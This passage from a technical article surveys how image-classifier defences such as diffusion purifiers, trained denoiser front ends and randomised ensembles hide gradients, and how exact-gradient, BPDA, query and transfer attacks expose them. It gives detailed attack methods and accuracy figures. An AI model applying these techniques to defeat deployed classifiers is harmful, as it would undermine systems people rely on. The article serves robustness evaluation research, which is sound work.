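The designers said that the added rounding was not fundamental to their method and that they had left it out of the paper for lack of space. Carlini objected that if the defence needed the rounding to work, the paper should have described it, and if it did not, the original version was insecure. The designers also said that the second version needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini says he asked them for details six times in six weeks and that they supplied new code only after he had published his criticism.

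Neither BPDA nor the exact derivative is safer by default. The original test used BPDA where the exact derivative would have worked, while the next test needed BPDA but used an exact derivative instead.

### Cleaning an image in a hundred passes

Sabre's gradient cost little to compute. Diffusion purification is a harder case, because its exact gradient exists but for years seemed too expensive. In 2022, Nie, Guo and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, as a front end called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the incoming image x:

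noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and α determines how much of the image remains. With the usual settings for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1. This is five times the usual attack radius, large enough to obscure the attacker's changes. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one.

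All these operations are differentiable, but each step is a pass through a large neural network, and ordinary backpropagation must store the results of all 100. At the rate that *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* gives for a 2-gigabyte model, 100 steps would need more than 450 gigabytes of memory, while a large graphics processor of the kind used in these experiments has 40 gigabytes. The SRBlock has six times as many steps, but each needs only a little arithmetic per pixel.

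Most testers therefore approximated the gradient:

- BPDA with the identity skips the purifier in the backward pass. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives the time and memory needed for the full gradient as the reason for using it.
- The adjoint method, which DiffPure's designers used, finds the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the purification in reverse. It stores very little.
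- The surrogate method replaces the 100 short steps with, for example, 10 long ones while the attack is running. The finished images still go through the full purifier.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, introduced the surrogate method. They pointed out that the numerical solver limits the accuracy of the adjoint method. They also noted that most designers considered BPDA the strongest attack, although nobody had properly compared it with attacks using the full gradient.

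*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how several front ends alter clean images. Blurs and JPEG compression left the structure of a picture mostly intact, so BPDA could reasonably approximate them with the identity. Diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes even when there was no attack to remove, which gave good reason to doubt BPDA against them.

*Keep It Real* (2025) trained a network to copy a diffusion purifier and used the copy's derivative, but this attack also failed. The paper suggests that the copy may not have captured how much the purifier's output varies between runs. An attack using the real gradient of a weaker purifier with only nine steps succeeded, but took two days on two large graphics processors.

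### Storing the images but not the network

Checkpointing makes the exact gradient affordable by computing parts of the purification twice. For each attack step, it works as follows:

1. Run the purifier forwards. After each of the 100 steps, save the current image and the random noise, but nothing from inside the network.
2. Run the backbone on the purified image and backpropagate to get v, the gradient at the purifier's output.
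3. Load the image saved just before the last purification step and run that step again, this time keeping its intermediate results. Pass v back through the step, then discard the intermediate results.
4. Repeat this for the second-to-last step and so on, back to the noisy image. Multiply by √α to get the gradient at the original pixels.

With checkpointing, memory has to hold only one pass through the network at a time, plus the saved images. A hundred CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each take about 1.2 megabytes. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that checkpointing roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant. Ordinary backpropagation through another purifier ran out of memory after 150 steps.

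Checkpointing runs each purification step a second time to compute the gradient, and the second run has to match the first. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that in earlier implementations it often didn't. A common software library stores the time at each step in one number format, while the checkpointing code may use another. The rounding errors are tiny, but they make the attack differentiate slightly different steps from the ones the purifier took. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, the error in the gradient grew with the length of the purification, and at DiffPure's usual setting it was as large as the correct gradient.

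Another published attack, *DiffHammer*, saved images from short purification steps and then backpropagated as if the steps had been twice as long. On Kassis and colleagues' test image, this also produced an error about as large as the gradient. An attack described as using the "full gradient" can therefore still use an incorrect one. Du and colleagues checked their own gradients against ordinary backpropagation, and the two agreed to between six and seven decimal places.

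### What accuracy fell to

The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 classifier at a radius of 8/255, using the adjoint method with 20 random draws per gradient. Du and colleagues compared the adjoint method with three others at the same radius, using PGD with 100 steps and 20 draws. They classified each attacked image by averaging the backbone's logits over 50 purifications.

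| Gradient used by PGD | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 93.33% | 91.67% |
| BPDA with the identity | 93.72% | 86.08% |
| Surrogate with fewer steps | 87.06% | 50.59% |
| Exact, by checkpointing | 93.33% | 41.76% |

Attacks using the adjoint method had almost no effect, although Du and colleagues tested it on fewer than the 510 images they used for the other methods. It was also the slowest, taking 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for the exact gradient and about 4 for the surrogate. The surrogate achieves most of the exact gradient's effect in much less time, so it is a reasonable first test but a poor basis for a final robustness figure.

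The result also helps to settle why earlier attacks failed. Computing the gradient exactly more than halved accuracy, so the gradient must have remained usable over 100 steps for many images. Exact computation would not have helped if the gradient had vanished or exploded, which *DiffAttack* (2023) listed among the obstacles to attacking these purifiers, along with memory and randomness.

Robust accuracy fell similarly on ImageNet. Du and colleagues used a radius of 4/255, 50 steps and 20 draws on 100 images. DiffPure's designers had reported 40.93% and 44.39% for two classifiers, and attacking with the exact gradient reduced these to 22% and 34%.

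Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a larger classifier. Their attacks used a radius of 8/255, up to 100 steps and 10 draws. They counted failures in two ways. The first counted an image as a failure if any of ten purified copies was misclassified, and the second only if the majority label was wrong. GDMP, the second defence in the table, is a diffusion purifier that uses the incoming image to guide each step.

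| Defence and gradient | Accuracy if one error counts | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure, exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP, exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The majority-vote figure for DiffPure, 39.45%, is close to Du and colleagues' 41.76%. The two teams used different classifiers, images and code, so the match is partly luck, but it makes it less likely that either gradient computation still has a bug.

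Kassis and colleagues also repeated another team's exact-gradient test, using 20 steps and 10 draws at 8/255. They counted an image as a failure if the classifier mislabelled any of 20 purifications of the final attacked image. DiffPure's accuracy was 30.86%, down from 56.25% in the earlier test. They attribute the difference to faults in the earlier gradient code.

About 40% accuracy at 8/255 is real protection for a backbone that would otherwise have almost none. But it is lower than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network achieved under 20-step PGD, and far below the accuracy of today's best adversarially trained models. The purifier also needs 100 network passes per image. A stronger attack could reduce its accuracy further. Kassis and colleagues reduced majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.13% or less, using 128 draws, with changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring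 pixels. However, their attack limits the perceptual difference between the original and altered images rather than the change to each pixel, so its results are not directly comparable.

They argue that the exact gradient succeeds because the attack in effect targets the denoising network rather than the classifier. The denoiser is a neural network with errors, and small changes to its input can steer it towards an image that the classifier gets wrong. DiffPure's designers had expected the purified image always to look natural, because the denoiser had learned what natural images look like. The paper presents its explanation as a theorem in which the attack "optimizes" the denoiser's weights, but those weights do not change, and the theorem cannot predict how many images will fail. The drop from 72.27% to 39.45% is better evidence that the purifier's own response helps the attacker.

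### Lucky draws

A wrong gradient makes a defence look stronger than it is, but careless counting of successful attacks can make a defence with random preprocessing look weaker. *DiffAttack* used a different loss and backpropagated in segments, and reported that DiffPure kept 46.88% accuracy. When Du and colleagues averaged 50 purifications of each image from this attack, accuracy was 61.57%, apparently because many of the recorded successes had depended on one unlucky purification. With their exact gradient, the same form of PGD, which adjusts its own step size, reduced accuracy to 42.75%.

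The same effect may explain why attacks using the adjoint method lowered accuracy so little in Du and colleagues' test, when DiffPure's designers had reported 70.64% robust accuracy against such attacks. DiffPure's designers used AutoAttack, which can count a chance error as a successful attack.

Purifying each image only once also makes the results noisy. Du and colleagues repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 purifications per image, the three results differed by at most about three percentage points.

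Whether a single error should count against a defence depends on what the attacker can do. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that it should, because an attacker can often resubmit the same image. This is reasonable for a spam filter that anyone can try repeatedly. But the count also includes errors that the attack did little to cause. Checking ten purifications at each of 100 attack steps means up to 1,000 checks. If each check had a 0.1% chance of an error, 1,000 checks would produce at least one error 63% of the time.

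The majority-vote column shows the effect of the gradient more reliably, because one unlucky purification cannot decide the result. Under majority vote, replacing BPDA with the exact gradient lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 33 percentage points and GDMP's by 37.

Wang and colleagues also claim that averaging gradients over random draws can mislead the attack, because some purifications are easy to fool and others are not, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues re-ran it with corrected gradients and found little benefit. Under majority vote, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28%, only three images better than the ordinary attack, and it did clearly worse on GDMP. When a single error was enough for the attack to succeed, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute this difference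 to random variation, but it amounts to 18 images out of 256, so the idea may have some value against a defence that classifies each image only once.

### Purifiers with a gradient inside

An attack on a guided purifier can miss part of the gradient in a less obvious way. At each step, GDMP computes the gradient of the distance between the current image and the input, and uses it to move the current image closer to the input. The input therefore affects the result through both the initial noisy copy and the guidance at every step, and an end-to-end attack has to include all of these paths in its gradient.

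The guidance is a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. By default, standard software treats a gradient it has already computed as a constant, so the attack's gradient omits the guidance's contribution without warning. Kassis and colleagues measured the resulting error on one image. For a moderately long purification with GDMP, it was more than 10,000 times the size of the gradient that included the guidance.

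MimicDiffusion goes further than GDMP by starting from pure noise and using the incoming image only as guidance, so an attack that treats the guidance as constant gets no gradient with respect to the input pixels. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the gradient computation included the guidance, AutoAttack at 8/255 with 128 draws reduced this to 25.78% under majority vote, and to 2.73% when one error in 128 purifications counted as a successful attack.

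*TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier that runs its own optimisation on each image. The paper meets the same requirement by keeping the second derivatives when attacking this defence, and notes that an attack without them is not truly white-box.

Other recent designers have made the full gradient easier to compute. *NADD* (2026) describes a purifier with 38 steps, few enough to compute the full gradient, and tests it with 20 draws. *PurSAMERE* (2026) still uses BPDA for its main evidence. It reports an average accuracy of 66.23% across three kinds of limit on the attacker's changes, and its main comparisons use BPDA with 20 steps and either a fixed random sequence or 10 draws. DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA was twice its accuracy under the exact gradient. PurSAMERE's purifier works differently, so its accuracy would not necessarily fall as far, but a good BPDA result for a new purifier is weak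 evidence until someone has also tested it with the exact gradient.

### When the exact derivative is the right tool

The exact derivative was the right choice for the denoising network, Sabre's original filter and DiffPure. Each is smooth enough that its derivative still approximates how the output changes when the attacker moves the pixels by a useful amount. The exact derivative also includes effects that the identity approximation omits, such as how a diffusion model rearranges an image.

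The saturated networks had a true gradient, but 32-bit arithmetic lost it. Lowering the gain, a small departure from the exact computation, recovered the gradient's signs. Sabre's rounding needed a larger departure, because its true slope is zero and the slope of the smooth version pointed the wrong way.

A purifier based on an energy model shows that the boundary between these cases can depend on a single design choice. The energy model is a network U that gives low values to natural-looking images. The purifier moves the image towards lower energy in 1,500 small steps:

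new image = x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · z

Here η sets the step size and z is fresh noise. The Jacobian of one step is I − (η²/2)H, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of U. The original model used leaky ReLU units, whose graph is two straight lines joined at a corner. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so H is zero except where the pieces meet. Each Jacobian is then exactly the identity, and so is the product of all 1,500.

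For this purifier, the exact gradient is therefore the same as BPDA with the identity. Du and colleagues measured 53.5% robust accuracy on the original model, then trained a smooth version with the corners rounded off. At 8/255, with 100 steps and 20 draws, the smooth version's accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact gradient.

The original purifier probably has a similar weakness. Its slope changes abruptly at the corners instead of gradually, and a derivative taken between them does not capture those changes, just as the derivative of rounding does not capture the jumps. An attacker could try BPDA with the rounded-corner version as the substitute instead of the identity. Du and colleagues leave models with such corners to future work, so the 53.5% figure has not yet been tested against an attack that accounts for the purifier's response.

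## A trained denoiser whose exact gradient misleads the attack

PGD was much stronger against Du and colleagues' smoothed purifier when it used the exact gradient than when it used the identity in its place. Boytsov and colleagues built a front end that gives the opposite result. On CIFAR-10, the classifier behind it had 88% accuracy when PGD followed the exact gradient and 0% when PGD ignored the front end's derivative.

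### One epoch of training

The front end is DnCNN, a standard network for removing noise from photographs. Its layers estimate the noise in an image, and a skip connection carries the image itself around those layers to the output, where the network subtracts the estimate. If n(x) is the estimated noise, the front end is

g(x) = x − n(x)

Boytsov and colleagues put this denoiser in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and adversarially trained only the denoiser, using PGD attacks on the whole model. They trained for at most one epoch (one pass through the training images) at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. Ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens of epochs at much higher rates. The method worked every time they tried it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of images the same size as CIFAR-10's) and ImageNet, with backbones that included convolutional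 networks and vision transformers.

Few people would expect this front end to mask gradients. It is differentiable except at the corners of its ReLU units, which most ordinary classifiers also have. It doesn't round anything, draw random values or repeat an operation hundreds of times. Two of its components, skip connections and batch normalization (which rescales the values inside a network), are popular because they help stop gradients from vanishing or exploding.

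The chain rule shows why a skip connection is no guarantee. Let N be the Jacobian of the noise estimate and v the backbone's own gradient. The exact gradient is then

∇ₓL = v − Nᵀv

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) splits the gradient in the same way for networks with many skip connections. The first term passes through the skip connection to the pixels unchanged, but the second can be larger, because a small noise estimate can still have steep slopes, as the ripple did.

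With thousands of pixels, even shallow slopes can flip many of the gradient's signs. Suppose that every output pixel's noise estimate responds to every input pixel with a slope of +0.1 or −0.1, chosen at random, and that the entries of v are all the same size. Each entry of Nᵀv is then a sum of 3,072 terms. Most of them cancel, but the total is still typically 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, times the size of an entry of v. As a result, about 43% of the signs in the exact gradient differ from those in v, almost the same share as for the ripple.

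If the slopes stayed the same across the whole attack radius, those reversed signs would be correct and an attacker should follow them. They mislead the attack only if the slopes change over distances much shorter than the radius.

### Results for single models

The table gives the accuracy that the 2024 preprint reports with the front end in place. The CIFAR-10 results use 500 images and a radius of 8/255, and the ImageNet results use 200 images and a radius of 4/255. The ranges are 99% confidence intervals.

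| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 ± 3% | 97 ± 2% | 70 ± 8% | 82 ± 8% |
| PGD, exact gradient | 88 ± 4% | 96 ± 2% | 68 ± 9% | 79 ± 8% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75 ± 5% | 85 ± 4% | 28 ± 8% | 48 ± 9% |
| Square | 1 ± 1% | 1 ± 2% | 2 ± 3% | 21 ± 8% |
| PGD, finite differences | 5 ± 2% | 10 ± 3% | 23 ± 8% | 62 ± 9% |
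| PGD, front end skipped backwards | 0% | 0 ± 1% | 0% | 0% |

PGD with the exact gradient took 50 steps from each of five starting points, and the same attack reduced the accuracy of the undefended backbones to about 0%. The version that skipped the front end took only 10 steps, also from five starting points. Where this version fooled the model on every image, the team could not calculate an interval. But if the true accuracy were above 1%, the chance of seeing no correct answers in a sample of 500 would be less than 1%.

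Square is AutoAttack's query-based attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Finite-difference PGD takes ordinary PGD steps but estimates each slope from two values of the loss, one with the pixels slightly brighter and one with them slightly darker. On CIFAR-10, ten of these steps from a single starting point broke models that 50 steps with the exact gradient had barely affected.

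Finite differences were weaker on ImageNet, with or without the front end. To save queries, the team estimated one slope for five 8 × 8 squares at a time, so 320 positions in the photograph shared it. Under this attack, the vision transformer kept 60% accuracy without the front end and 62% with it. Across all four models, the front end changed the accuracy under Square or finite differences by at most three percentage points.

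The attack in the last row is a simplified form of BPDA. Because g(x) is so close to x here, Boytsov and colleagues computed the backbone's gradient at x instead of at g(x), which makes the attack front-end-blind. The same kind of attack made the retina filter look robust, but here it is the attack that reveals the weakness.

### Choosing among three models at random

The full AutoAttack package includes Square, so it would have revealed the vulnerability of the single models in the table. Boytsov and colleagues next built ensembles that resist Square as well. Each ensemble contains three models of the same type and picks one at random whenever it classifies an image or computes a gradient. Square checks whether its last change raised the loss by comparing the values before and after, and this comparison becomes unreliable when the two values may come from different models.

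The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of the front end from that of the random choice:

| Model | PGD, exact gradient | Square | PGD, finite differences | PGD, front end skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, no front end | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| One, with front end | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Three, no front ends | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Three, with front ends | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

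Random choice weakens the query attacks and the front end weakens PGD, so the combination resists both. But an attack that skips the front ends still reduces accuracy to 3%.

The team had not expected ordinary PGD to break the ensemble without front ends, since the attack did not average over the three models. They found that networks with the same architecture share adversarial images, so a step computed on one usually works on the others.

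On ImageNet, choosing randomly among three networks without front ends gave no protection. The Square attack left 2% accuracy on three ResNet-18s and 18% on three vision transformers, the same as on single networks. With front ends, accuracy rose to 48% and 69%. One explanation is that the three ImageNet backbones were nearly identical, so only the separately trained front ends made the models differ.

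### 90.8% or 18.2%

The largest gap appeared when the backbones were adversarially trained. The team trained backbones at three radii, added the front ends and attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They also ran a transfer attack, which uses AutoAttack's version of PGD to craft adversarial images against the backbone alone. The gradient column gives accuracy after all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and both AutoAttack columns include Square.

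| Training radius | One model, gradient attacks | One model, AutoAttack | One model, transfer | Ensemble, AutoAttack | Ensemble, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0 ± 4.3% | 15.2 ± 3.2% | 90.8 ± 2.5% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |
| 4/255 | 90.6% | 56.4 ± 4.4% | 32.6 ± 4.1% | 89.0 ± 2.8% | 35.6 ± 4.3% |
| 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8 ± 4.3% | 43.6 ± 4.4% | 80.2 ± 3.5% | 45.2 ± 4.4% |

The abstract of the paper's final version, published in the journal *TMLR* in 2025, includes the ensemble result from the first row. In the abstract, Boytsov and colleagues describe their main aim as exposing AutoAttack's weaknesses. Taken at face value, 90.8% would beat the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench by 17 percentage points.

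AutoAttack also ranks the three ensembles in the wrong order. The ensemble whose backbones had the least adversarial training scores highest under AutoAttack and lowest under the transfer attack. The ensembles' clean accuracies are 94.4%, 92.2% and 84.8%, and AutoAttack lowers them by only three to five points, so its ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images.

Randomness is not the only cause, because the single model in the first row has none and still kept 41.0% accuracy under the standard package, compared with 15.2% under the transfer attack. FAB, one of the package's gradient attacks, was supposed to be resistant to masking. When run after the other gradient attacks, it did not fool any of the three single models on any additional images.

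AutoAttack makes the problem easy to miss. When it detects a randomised model, it prints a warning and suggests a version that averages 20 gradients at each step. That version leaves out Square, so all its attacks depend on the gradient. Boytsov and colleagues put Square back for their tests. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but people also use AutoAttack outside that leaderboard. They can randomise a model by accident, for example by leaving a network in training mode, where it may keep switching off units at random.

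To test whether AutoAttack fails on randomised ensembles in general, the team built three without front ends, each combining three architectures. The members were adversarially trained at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, and their average accuracies under PGD were 30%, 47% and 52% respectively. Ordinary PGD against the whole ensemble left accuracy at 64 to 67%. AutoAttack, which averages over the random choice, left it at 29%, 42% and 47%, slightly below the members' averages.

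So AutoAttack can work against random choice when the gradients are useful. It may still somewhat overestimate the robustness of these ensembles, because *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that PGD-based attacks do so.

### The evidence for masking

Boytsov and colleagues offer three arguments that the front end masks the gradient. One is that accuracy falls too slowly as the radius grows. At a radius of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that uses more than one label. The measured accuracy of the models with front ends did not reach zero even at that radius. Adversarially trained networks without front ends lost accuracy quickly, so the attack could make use of a larger radius.

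This proves that the attack misses adversarial images at a radius of 1, but it may not miss many at 8/255, because an attack could work well close to the image and fail only further out. The result also doesn't identify the cause. Mahmood and colleagues also found that accuracy on a network called VGG-16 didn't fall steadily as the radius grew, and they traced the masking in their ballot classifiers to floating-point arithmetic.

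The success of the query attacks is better evidence, because they work at the radius of interest and produce actual adversarial images. An attack that uses only the loss should not beat one that also has a useful gradient. The team confirmed this on three adversarially trained ResNets without front ends, using 2,000 images. Finite-difference PGD reduced accuracy to 53%, 62% and 65%, while exact PGD reduced it to 42%, 53% and 52%.

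The comparison fails when something else weakens the query attacks. For the vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy was 62% under finite differences and 48% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, so a tester with only those two figures would have seen no sign of masking. The comparison would also be misleading for the random ensembles, because Square is weak against them with or without front ends.

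The strongest argument is that attacks which bypass the front end fool the complete model. With ordinary backbones, almost no accuracy remains, so the front end gives essentially no protection. The transfer results for adversarially trained backbones are only upper bounds, and the remaining protection probably comes from the backbone. For instance, the 43.6% in the last row is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under PGD with no front end.

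Boytsov and colleagues also checked that numerical errors had not destroyed the gradient. They recorded it during 50-step attacks on ResNet-152, with and without the front end, for 500 images from each dataset. No value was infinite or undefined, and only 10 to 30% were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value. The denoiser's gradient is therefore available to the attacker, unlike that of Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks, so the problem must be the gradient's direction.

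### Where the misleading gradient comes from

The experiment shows that the recipe produces masking, but not how. One clue is that the extreme values of the recorded gradients were roughly 10 to 100 times larger with the front end. Yet the front end hardly changes the image, so slopes that steep cannot continue for long in one direction. This fits a noise estimate that stays small but varies rapidly. The success of finite differences on CIFAR-10 also fits this explanation, because measuring the loss at two separate points averages out any variation between them.

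Adversarial training could create such a surface. It lowers the loss at the attacked images that PGD finds, but not necessarily at nearby images that PGD didn't reach. Because the backbone is frozen and the front end barely alters the picture, training can do little to make the model truly robust. It may be easier to lower the loss along the paths that PGD takes and leave it high elsewhere.

Networks trained on FGSM images can also have misleading gradients close to each image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that adversarial images made on an undefended network often still fooled such networks. The denoiser's misleading gradients must extend well beyond the image's immediate neighbourhood, because it was trained with PGD and resists 50 attack steps from each of five random starts.

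Because the learning rate was tiny, the denoiser may already have had the irregular slopes before adversarial training began. Running the same attacks on the front end before training, and at several points during it, would show whether training created the irregularity or enlarged it.

Boytsov and colleagues found only one earlier report of a training procedure that made a fully differentiable convolutional network more resistant to PGD. That procedure, differentially private training, limits what a network can reveal about any one training example. The effect appeared only on handwritten digits and only when accuracy was already low.

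The more recent *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* compares classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with ordinary ones. The reinforcement-trained networks had smaller gradients, and the direction of the gradient changed more from one PGD step to the next. Unstable directions may also explain why the denoiser's gradient misleads the attack, but the denoiser's extreme gradients were larger, so the two cases differ. Measuring how well successive PGD steps agree, with and without the denoiser, would test this directly.

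Another possible measurement comes from *DRIFT*, which checks its own defence by comparing the computed slope along random directions with the slope between two nearby points. The two slopes agreed closely, but the points were at most 0.01 from the image in Euclidean distance. Spread over the roughly 150,000 pixel values of an ImageNet photograph, that is about 0.00003 per value, or about 1/600 of an attack radius of 4/255. The ripple would pass this check, because its exact slope is correct over such a short distance. The comparison would be informative about the denoiser only at distances closer to the attack radius.

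### When backpropagation is not enough

The exact gradient was the right choice against the retina filter and DiffPure. A tester who generalized from those cases would attack the denoiser end to end and report 88% accuracy for a model whose robust accuracy is 0%. The software would give no error and the gradients would have no obvious fault. The attacker therefore needs to try both the exact derivative and a substitute, even when every operation in the front end is differentiable.

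The identity function was an easy substitute to find because the denoiser returns almost the same image it receives. A front end with equally misleading gradients and an output far from its input would be harder to attack. Finite differences could still estimate the gradient, but estimating each component separately takes two evaluations of the loss for every color channel of every pixel. Each PGD step would then need 6,144 evaluations on a CIFAR-10 image and about 301,000 on an ImageNet photograph.

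## Telling hidden gradients from real robustness

On CIFAR-10, PGD failed against Boytsov and colleagues' denoiser when it followed the exact gradient, but succeeded when it estimated the gradient from changes in the loss. A tester can check any defence this way, without backpropagation. Finding an adversarial image proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed search may have a cause other than robustness.

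### Estimating the gradient from the loss

It is much cheaper to change all the pixels at once in random directions than to change them one at a time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* gives a widely used formula:

estimate = (1/m) · Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

Here f is the loss, each uᵢ is a random direction drawn from a normal distribution, μ sets the size of the change, and m is the number of directions. The estimate adds directions that raise the loss and subtracts those that lower it. It takes m + 1 evaluations of f.

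An estimate from few directions is rough but still useful. The table assumes a linear loss with 3,072 slopes of equal size. Its last column compares one FGSM step using the estimate with one using the true gradient.

| Random directions | Correct signs | Share of the full rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 43% |
| 3,072 | 84% | 68% |

PGD can make up for many of these errors by taking more steps, because each step draws new directions.

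The choice of μ matters more against a preprocessing front end than against an ordinary network. If μ is tiny, the estimate reproduces the local slope, which is misleading on the ripple. The change in loss may also be too small to register in 32-bit arithmetic. A μ closer to the attack radius avoids both problems, but it blurs any real detail in the loss at smaller scales.

### Random search

The Square attack recolours squares of the image at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss, without estimating a gradient. This takes few queries on undefended networks. In the *Gradient Confusion* experiments, Square fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.38% of images within 1,000 queries at a radius of 0.05, and a successful attack took 112 queries on average.

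The same paper proposes a defence that makes this check fail. It changes the probabilities the model returns, but never the top class. Every adversarial image for the original model therefore still works, and the model is as robust as before. Yet Square's success rate fell to 30.71%, and the success rate of Bandit, an attack that estimates gradients, fell from 98.03% to 28.12%.

The defence chooses the probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points away from the true one. The paper proves that, for small steps, random search then makes the wrong decision with a probability of at least the angle between the two gradients divided by 180°. On ten ImageNet images, many of the angles were near 50°, which means a wrong decision about 28% of the time. A tester with access to the model can read the backbone's own scores instead. The defence would not affect an attack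 that uses only the predicted label.

Preprocessors can also unintentionally make attackers waste queries. *Preprocessors Matter!* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that a single preprocessor could make attacks that see only the predicted label up to seven times less effective. Many changes to the input don't change the preprocessor's output. For example, if a system shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 224 by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest, about 95% of the original pixels have no effect on the prediction, and an attacker who doesn't know this spends queries on them.

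The researchers could identify the preprocessor with a few hundred queries, and an attack that took it into account was as effective as one on the classifier alone. So a query attack that does badly against a preprocessor is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was designed for it.

### Images made on another model

A transfer attack from a model with usable gradients takes even less compute. For a preprocessing front end, the obvious source model is the backbone without it. This attack revealed the denoiser's gradient masking, but a designer can train a front end to resist exactly the images it produces.

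*DRIFT* describes a defence that passes each ImageNet picture through one of four small filters, chosen at random. In one version, the filters were trained only to preserve accuracy and to resist PGD images made on the backbone. With a ResNet behind them, accuracy was 75.66% under PGD computed on the backbone at radius 4/255, but 3.70% under PGD computed through the filters. Testing only with images transferred from the backbone would have made a model with almost no robustness look robust.

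The final version has 80.95% accuracy under Square on the same backbone, but the paper lists this result among attacks by someone unaware of the defence. Square tests a front end only if its queries pass through that front end.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masking. Each compares two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other.

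When a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack has probably become stuck, as PGD did on the ripple. But PGD can also lose because its steps are too short to reach the radius, as in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests. It also did less damage than FGSM to two of the networks behind the retina filter, where neither attack used the filter's gradient.

**A query or transfer attack beats a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker also has the gradient, so a worse result means something is wrong with the white-box attack. The cause may be hidden gradients, but it may also be too few steps. This sign can be absent even when gradients are hidden if something else weakens the query attack, as in the random ensembles that resisted the Square attack.

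**An unlimited attack sometimes fails.** At a radius of 1, the attacker can use any image, so accuracy should fall to zero. Sabre's results broke a version of this rule at a radius of 0.5. The cause may again be step size rather than gradient masking, since twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 40/255, however large the radius.

If random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses, this suggests hidden gradients, because a directed search should do at least as well as guessing. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the attack radius. With a randomised defence, though, that many tries will turn up chance errors that have little to do with the attacker's changes. Finding no adversarial images is very weak evidence of robustness. For a linear model with 3,072 weights of equal size, the best of 100,000 random sign patterns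 raises the loss by only about 8% as much as FGSM does.

**A larger radius does not increase the attack's success.** Every image within a small radius is also within a larger one, so accuracy under attack should fall or stay level as the radius grows. Mahmood and colleagues' ballot study shows that a plateau can occur without gradient masking. Under attack, the accuracy of a linear classifier was 50% at radius 4/255 and still 49.9% at 32/255, then 0% at 64/255. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is the same everywhere, so masking did not cause the plateau. It occurred because empty bubbles were easy to turn into marks, while filled ones needed a much larger change.

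Accuracy that stays level as the attack radius grows can have a harmless explanation, but accuracy that rises is harder to explain that way. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked their ResNet-20, its accuracy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. The attacker could have done better at 16/255 by reusing the images from 4/255, which also fall within the larger radius.

### Zero gradients without a defence

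The ResNet-20 had no front end or defensive training. Its gradients came out as zero because the computer had rounded its two probabilities to exactly 1 and 0.

Mahmood and colleagues took a version of the network trained only on clear marks and tested it on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. The gradient was zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000. Starting PGD from a random point does not reliably fix this, because the gradient can be zero there too.

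Their repair starts from the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which AutoAttack also uses:

loss = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

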